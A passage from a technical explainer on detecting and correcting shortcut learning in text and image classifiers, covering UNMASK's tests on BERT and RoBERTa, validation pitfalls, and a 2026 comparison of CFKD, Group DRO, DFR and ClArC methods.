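UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. It didn't confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it because the pattern is rare and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation. BERT's average change was nearly as large as for negation, and they estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. BERT may well rely on this pattern too.

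The results for film reviews were quite different. The ten best patterns were all words of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "worst". Eight of them appeared in enough examples to be tested, and none made a noticeable difference, with an average change of under 1 point. BERT evidently recognised the sentiment from the rest of the review when "worst" was gone. This supports the test, since it did not report shortcuts just because words correlated with labels. But because all ten patterns were sentiment words, UNMASK never tested whether BERT relied on a film's genre.

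For toxicity detection on the CivilComments dataset, all ten patterns passed for both models. Six involved words for religious, ethnic or sexual groups. When GPT-4o removed the names of ethnic and religious groups from comments, the probability of toxicity that BERT predicted fell by an average of 52 percentage points. UNMASK had no access to the dataset's demographic annotations, but its patterns covered six of the eight annotated groups, all except "male" and "female".

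The largest change, 67 points, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". This may not be a shortcut, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The edits are supposed to keep the comment toxic in some other way, so the result shows that BERT depends heavily on these words. A person still has to judge whether it should depend on them less.

### Costs and errors

One full run on the inference data cost $9.54 in language-model fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, $6.89 would have bought ten human rewrites. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, reduced the cost of the search for patterns to about $3, and the new model's candidates included nine of GPT-4o's ten final patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava did not use gpt-oss-120b to repeat the tests with edits.

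A reviewer with graduate-level training checked 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted. The edits had removed the pattern in 98 cases, and the label still fit in 94 (49 of the 50 toxic comments and 45 of the 50 inference pairs). The five failures among the inference pairs were borderline, for example where "never" had become "rarely". On sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them, Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time.

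Six errors in 100 would do limited damage in training data, but they could matter more in this test. The faulty edits mostly drift towards "neutral", and a good classifier should then lower its probability for the old label. Suppose 10% of the inference edits drifted and BERT's probability fell by 80 points on each. The drift alone would change the average by −8 points, about as much as UNMASK measured for negation. This assumption is extreme, since most of the drifts were slight, and RoBERTa showed almost no change for some patterns on the same edits. Still, checking more edits by hand would make the smaller effects more convincing.

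GPT-4o also removes several patterns at once when they occur together. A comment that loses both its insult and the name of an ethnic group counts towards both patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava say that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. In a stricter test on toxic comments, which removed one pattern at a time, all ten patterns except interjections still passed for BERT.

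UNMASK can only find features that a short program can detect. It can't find sarcasm, tone or most topics, which a person comparing two reviews might notice immediately.

### From confirmed patterns to a repaired classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava use UNMASK's edits for testing rather than training, citing Joshi and He's results. They use the one-line programs to sort the training data into groups by pattern and label, so that existing methods can give more weight to neglected groups without anyone labeling the groups by hand.

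For inference, the best of these methods raised accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch reliance on word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. Guessing gives 50%. For toxic comments, retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that UNMASK's elaborate search for patterns did not always work better than a simple list of the single words most strongly associated with each label. On toxic comments, UNMASK's patterns did better with the last-layer method (71.8% against 64.8%) but worse with a method that trains a second, deliberately simple model to absorb the shortcuts (66.0% against 69.3%). With the second method, UNMASK made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments that mention a group and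 less accurate on toxic ones, probably because it suppressed the link between group names and toxicity too strongly.

The search also works on data without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score language models' answers. In one part of the set, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety part, apologetic wording was a strong sign of the preferred answer (odds ratio 25.5). There was no model to test on edited answers, so these are only suspicions. A polite refusal, for example, may be the right answer to a dangerous request.

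### Asking a language model about its own answers

When the classifier is itself a language model, users can ask it how a review would have to change to get a different label. This needs no generator and no access to the model's internals. However, the reply is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and it can be wrong. Users can check it by giving the model the edited review in a new conversation and seeing whether the label changes.

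The suggested edit can fail in two ways. It may leave the model's answer unchanged, in which case it is not a counterfactual, or it may change the answer but be much larger than necessary. Suppose a language model behaves like the word-weight classifier and, when asked to edit "This horror film has a dull plot" so that its answer changes, suggests "This romance has a gripping plot". The edit changes the answer by raising the score from −2.5 to +2.5, but a person would agree that the new sentence is positive and find nothing to correct.

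Undoing the changes one at a time solves this problem. If we restore "dull", the model still predicts "positive", which is wrong and exposes the genre shortcut. If we restore "horror" instead, it predicts "negative", which is also wrong. A person can then label both sentences and add them to the training data. When an edit has many changes, a program can try the combinations, just as the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer restores unimportant pixels.

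An invalid edit is harder to use. If a model suggests changing the plot to change its answer, but the answer stays the same, a person learns that the model's explanation is unreliable in this case, but not what the answer depends on. Training the model to produce better explanations would not necessarily change how it classifies reviews. For correction, it is safer to test the model's suggested edits along with those from other generators, and have people judge only the ones that change the answer.

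## Checking that the correction worked, and comparing it with other remedies

Correction with judged counterfactuals can fail if the generator misses the shortcut, the teacher overlooks it, or the classifier switches to another one. The usual test is accuracy on validation data, which developers hold back from training. This test can miss all of these failures if the validation data contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

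### Why validation accuracy misleads

Suppose the bank sets aside 100 past applications for validation, with the same group sizes as in the earlier loan data. The table shows how many applicants three invented models classify correctly in each group.

| Model | Approve, flag 1 (45) | Approve, flag 0 (5) | Refuse, flag 1 (5) | Refuse, flag 0 (45) | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
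|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode rule | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Partly repaired | 43 | 2 | 4 | 43 | 92% | 77.8% | 40% |
| Income only | 38 | 4 | 4 | 39 | 85% | 82.8% | 80% |

Worst group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. If the bank chose a model by validation accuracy, it would keep the partly repaired one, which refuses three of the five deserving applicants from unflagged districts. It would even prefer the postcode rule to the model that uses only income.

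Real classifiers show the same problem. Delzer and Bender trained a network on tissue images in which the source hospital almost always indicated the diagnosis. The network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but its average group accuracy on balanced test data was 55.3%. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. The network classified every training image correctly, including the few that contradicted the shortcut, presumably because it had memorised them.

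Validation accuracy can fall even as a correction succeeds. In 2023, Bender and colleagues applied counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) to face photographs with a brightness shortcut. Accuracy on balanced test pictures rose while validation accuracy fell.

Group accuracies avoid this problem, but they require someone to have sorted the cases by the shortcut, and enough examples in each group. With only two validation examples in a group, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose there are two such groups, and a developer tries 100 settings that produce models no better than guessing on these groups. About 6 of the models (100 / 2⁴) will get all four examples right by luck.

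### Feedback accuracy

Bender and colleagues propose a measure that needs no group labels. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals made from validation data that the teacher accepts as true:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals.

If the bank generates 100 counterfactuals and the officer agrees in 30 cases that the right decision has changed, the feedback accuracy is 30%. If the officer accepts 85 of 100 new ones after retraining, it rises to 85%. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose with test accuracy on the faces. On bowel tissue, the two peaked at the same time, but validation accuracy did not peak with them.

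However, feedback accuracy relies on the same generator and teacher as the correction, so it misses the same faults they do. For refused applicants without the flag, a search for the nearest counterfactual could return a higher income every time. The officer would accept all these copies, and feedback accuracy for these applicants would be 100% even though the model still favours flagged postcodes. Officers who always agree with the model would give it a perfect score before any correction. The measure can also be too low, because a careful teacher will reject the generator's pictures if they contain adversarial noise, however good the classifier is.

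A failure in Delzer and Bender's experiments shows that this is a practical concern. They used feedback accuracy to decide which version of each CFKD-corrected classifier to keep. On one set of tissue images, the version they kept had the same average group accuracy as the uncorrected classifier (75.4%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (36.2% against 42.1%).

### The order of checks

The bank should first test the model on data from another source, such as applications from a region where the flagged districts are no richer than the rest. This requires correct labels but no knowledge of the shortcut. The sample doesn't have to be enormous, since with 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The new source may share the shortcut, so two sources are better than one. Higher accuracy on the new data is the best evidence that the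 correction helped, but it doesn't show why.

The next check is to generate fresh counterfactuals for the old and the new model, using inputs that were not used in the correction. A person who doesn't know which model each counterfactual comes from can count how often only the postcode has changed. Using a different generator and a different judge would make this check more independent than feedback accuracy. In 2025, Bender and colleagues published selected pictures from before and after correction, but a count would be stronger evidence.

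As a control, the bank then retrains the original model on the same copies, but with the officer's verdicts shuffled among them at random. If this model improves as much as the one trained on the real verdicts, the officer's knowledge did not cause the improvement. The attribution method CDEP failed a similar test with arbitrary masks.

Shuffled verdicts also put wrong labels into the training data, so the bank needs another control that uses plain augmentation. This control adds the same number of altered copies, made without using the model, and keeps their original labels. On the smiling faces, such copies alone achieved about two fifths of CFKD's improvement.

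Finally, someone should check whether a new shortcut has replaced the old one. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. This could happen with the loan data. Suppose the branch where people applied matches the right decision in 80% of past cases. The 80 judged copies change the postcode but not the branch, so in the enlarged data the postcode is right half the time and the branch still about 80%. A model that hasn't learned to use income now does best by relying on the branch.

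The group accuracies would not reveal this, because the bank has sorted its cases only by postcode. Another round of counterfactuals might reveal it, if the generator changes the branch. Delzer and Bender found two possible shortcuts of this kind by accident. In their sample, every tissue image partly covered by a black bar showed healthy tissue. Background colour also seemed to correlate with hair colour in their face photographs. They had no labels for either feature and did not test how much the classifiers relied on them.

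### Four other remedies

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses. It can also add C / √n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant. For a group of 8 this addition is seven times as large as for a group of 392. A large network can still memorise the 8 examples, which brings their loss close to zero without teaching it anything general. Group DRO therefore also needs a strong penalty on large parameters.

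Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network already detects the right feature but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. It retrains only that layer, using the same number of examples from each group, so the smallest group limits how much data it can use. The method works better if these examples were held out from the network's original training.

The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods look for a direction v in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. One way to find v is to subtract the average representation of pictures without the shortcut from the average representation of pictures with it. The pictures all come from a single class, because otherwise v would also reflect the feature that should decide the label.

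P-ClArC, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced, replaces each internal representation a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z)),

where v has length 1 and z is the average representation of pictures without the shortcut. Every picture then has the same value along v. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the smile and one for a watermark, with a = (3, 5) and z = (3, 1). If v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 1), and only the watermark signal has gone. But if v is slightly wrong, say (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.08, 2.44). P-ClArC has then removed almost two thirds of the smile signal and left part of the watermark's.

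As originally proposed, P-ClArC needs no retraining, but Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers. It alters every input, even those without the shortcut. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a variant that chooses which shortcuts to suppress for each input, but it appeared too late for Delzer and Bender to include.

RR-ClArC, from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), retrains the network with a penalty:

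L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)².

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, f(a) contains the output scores for each class, and m selects the classes the penalty applies to. The penalty is large if a small step along v would change the output. It resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applies to a direction inside the network rather than to marked pixels. It can therefore cover shortcuts that have no separate region in the picture, such as a colour cast.

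| Method | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The weight of each group in training | A group label for every training and validation example, and examples of every group |
| DFR | The last layer | Group labels for a balanced set, and examples of every group |
| P-ClArC | The internal representation | Labelled examples with and without the shortcut in at least one class |
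| RR-ClArC | The network's sensitivity to one direction | The same as P-ClArC |
| CFKD | The training data | A generator and a teacher, but no group labels |

### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study that compares these five methods. They used the five datasets from the earlier CFKD experiments: squares, smiling faces with a watermark, blond hair, Camelyon17 tissue images and rat follicles. Every dataset except the follicles came in two versions with 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut appears in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half of one class and 2% of the other.

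| Version | Class A without shortcut | Class A with shortcut | Class B without shortcut | Class B with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Asymmetric | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

With 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, each 1% group had eight training examples and two validation examples. The test sets for the squares, smiling faces and tissue were much larger, with 400 to 4,850 pictures per group. The follicle dataset was too small to resample, so Delzer and Bender used it as it was and kept 10% for testing.

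Delzer and Bender trained one network for each dataset, then applied every correction method to it. For CFKD, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) made four counterfactuals for each training and validation picture. They used an oracle trained on balanced data to judge these counterfactuals, then retrained the last layer on the original data plus the false ones. They ran only one round.

The table shows the results when the four other methods received the true group labels. Each cell lists the average group accuracy, then the worst group accuracy, both in per cent.

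| Dataset | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
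| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
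| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. It had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two more, but it led on worst group accuracy in only four. Averaged over all nine cases, CFKD is 5.1 percentage points ahead of RR-ClArC on average group accuracy (84.1% against 78.9%, with the gap calculated before rounding) and 2.9 points ahead on worst group accuracy (63.4% against 60.5%).

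On the symmetric version of the tissue images, CFKD came within 3 points of RR-ClArC on average group accuracy but was 23 points behind in the worst group, so the choice of measure matters. On the asymmetric version, CFKD did not help, while DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each added about 6 points. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals but could not find the cause. The counterfactuals seemed plausible, and nobody had an independent record of what correct ones should look like. A pathologist might have seen more, but the failure suggests that inspecting counterfactuals can't replace a test on independent data.

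### When nobody has labelled the groups

The four other methods used the true labels, which are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heat map for every picture, links pictures whose maps are similar, and looks for clusters in the resulting network. A person then decides whether each cluster reflects a shortcut.

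Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. Even then, they got good enough labels for only five of the nine datasets. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares. On the symmetric smiling faces, only 20% of the 30 pictures it put into one of the small groups belonged there. It produced nothing usable for blond hair, where the shortcut is a person's sex.

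| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD (no group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
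| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD now has the highest average group accuracy in four of five cases. RR-ClArC lost the most accuracy with the poorer labels, and on the follicles it fell below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. These results may still overstate how well the methods that use SpRAy work, because Delzer and Bender knew which shortcuts to look for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same clusters.

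Bad labels did not always ruin the correction. On the smiling faces, one version of RR-ClArC trained with them did about as well on the test data as the best version with true labels, but Delzer and Bender's procedure did not select it because it ranked only twelfth on the validation data. P-ClArC had a similar problem on the follicles even with true labels. The selected version scored 76.6%, while another way of calculating the direction v would have given 81.1%. The rankings of these two methods therefore partly reflect how hard it is to choose settings with so few validation examples.

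### How fair the comparison is

Bender, one of the study's two authors, devised CFKD, so the study can't serve as independent confirmation that the method works. It also overlaps with the 2025 experiments, which both authors worked on. The average group accuracies for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD match the earlier ones to the decimal on the follicles and all four symmetric datasets, so they are apparently the same results. Only the four asymmetric datasets provide new evidence about CFKD, which came first on two, second on one, and failed on one.

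The numbers that did change made the follicle result less impressive. DFR's average group accuracy rose from 73.3% in 2025 to 82.7%, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. The follicle test set has only about 150 pictures, so a lead that small could easily be chance. The uncorrected classifier's score also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%, so CFKD closed about 41% of the gap to a perfect score rather than 53%.

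As in most of the earlier CFKD experiments, an oracle trained on data without the shortcut replaced the human expert, which gave CFKD an advantage. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend held-out data, but Delzer and Bender gave it a balanced subset of the original training data so that all methods would start with the same pictures. On every dataset except the follicles, this subset had only 32 pictures, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly, so DFR had hardly any error left to learn from. On the follicles, the subset had 372 pictures, the network initially got 81.6% of them right, and DFR came second. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start instead of repairing a finished one.

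Other choices put CFKD at a disadvantage. The study gave the other methods true group labels in the main comparison, and it tuned the ClArC methods extensively but ran CFKD mostly with default settings. It is hard to say which side benefited more overall. The study used only one type of network and considered one shortcut at a time, and its tables do not show how much the results vary between runs.

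Comparisons by independent researchers would help to settle this. Delzer and Bender say that, to their knowledge, no existing independent benchmark suite includes CFKD or RR-ClArC. Other correction methods have often had mixed results on those suites, and ordinary training sometimes did just as well, so there is good reason to be cautious about any method that only its developers have tested.

### Computing time and human work

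DFR required the least computation, typically finishing after a few passes through its small dataset. Computing P-ClArC's direction took seconds, and retraining usually took one or two minutes. Group DRO often took several hundred passes through the training data, but never more than two hours. RR-ClArC made each pass 10% to 100% slower than ordinary training and sometimes needed over 200 passes. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also needed many runs to find good settings, which varied even between two versions of the same dataset.

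CFKD required the most computation, mainly to generate four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 pictures. Bender and colleagues later measured SCE's speed at almost 14 hours per 1,000 counterfactuals. At that speed, all 4,000 would take about 56 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the diffusion model. Because CFKD required so much computation, Delzer and Bender could not search for better settings when it failed on the tissue images. A faster generator such as DiDAE would reduce the time considerably.

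With a human teacher, the 4,000 judgements could cost more than the computing. They would take about 11 hours at the labelling rate from the EluciDebug experiment, or 73 hours at the slower rate from Kölmel and colleagues' experiment. If the shortcut is already known and easy to see, a person could instead mark which of the 1,000 pictures contain it, in about 3 hours at the faster rate, and then use RR-ClArC or Group DRO. CFKD's extra cost is easier to justify when nobody knows the shortcut, or when the training data contain no examples that contradict it.
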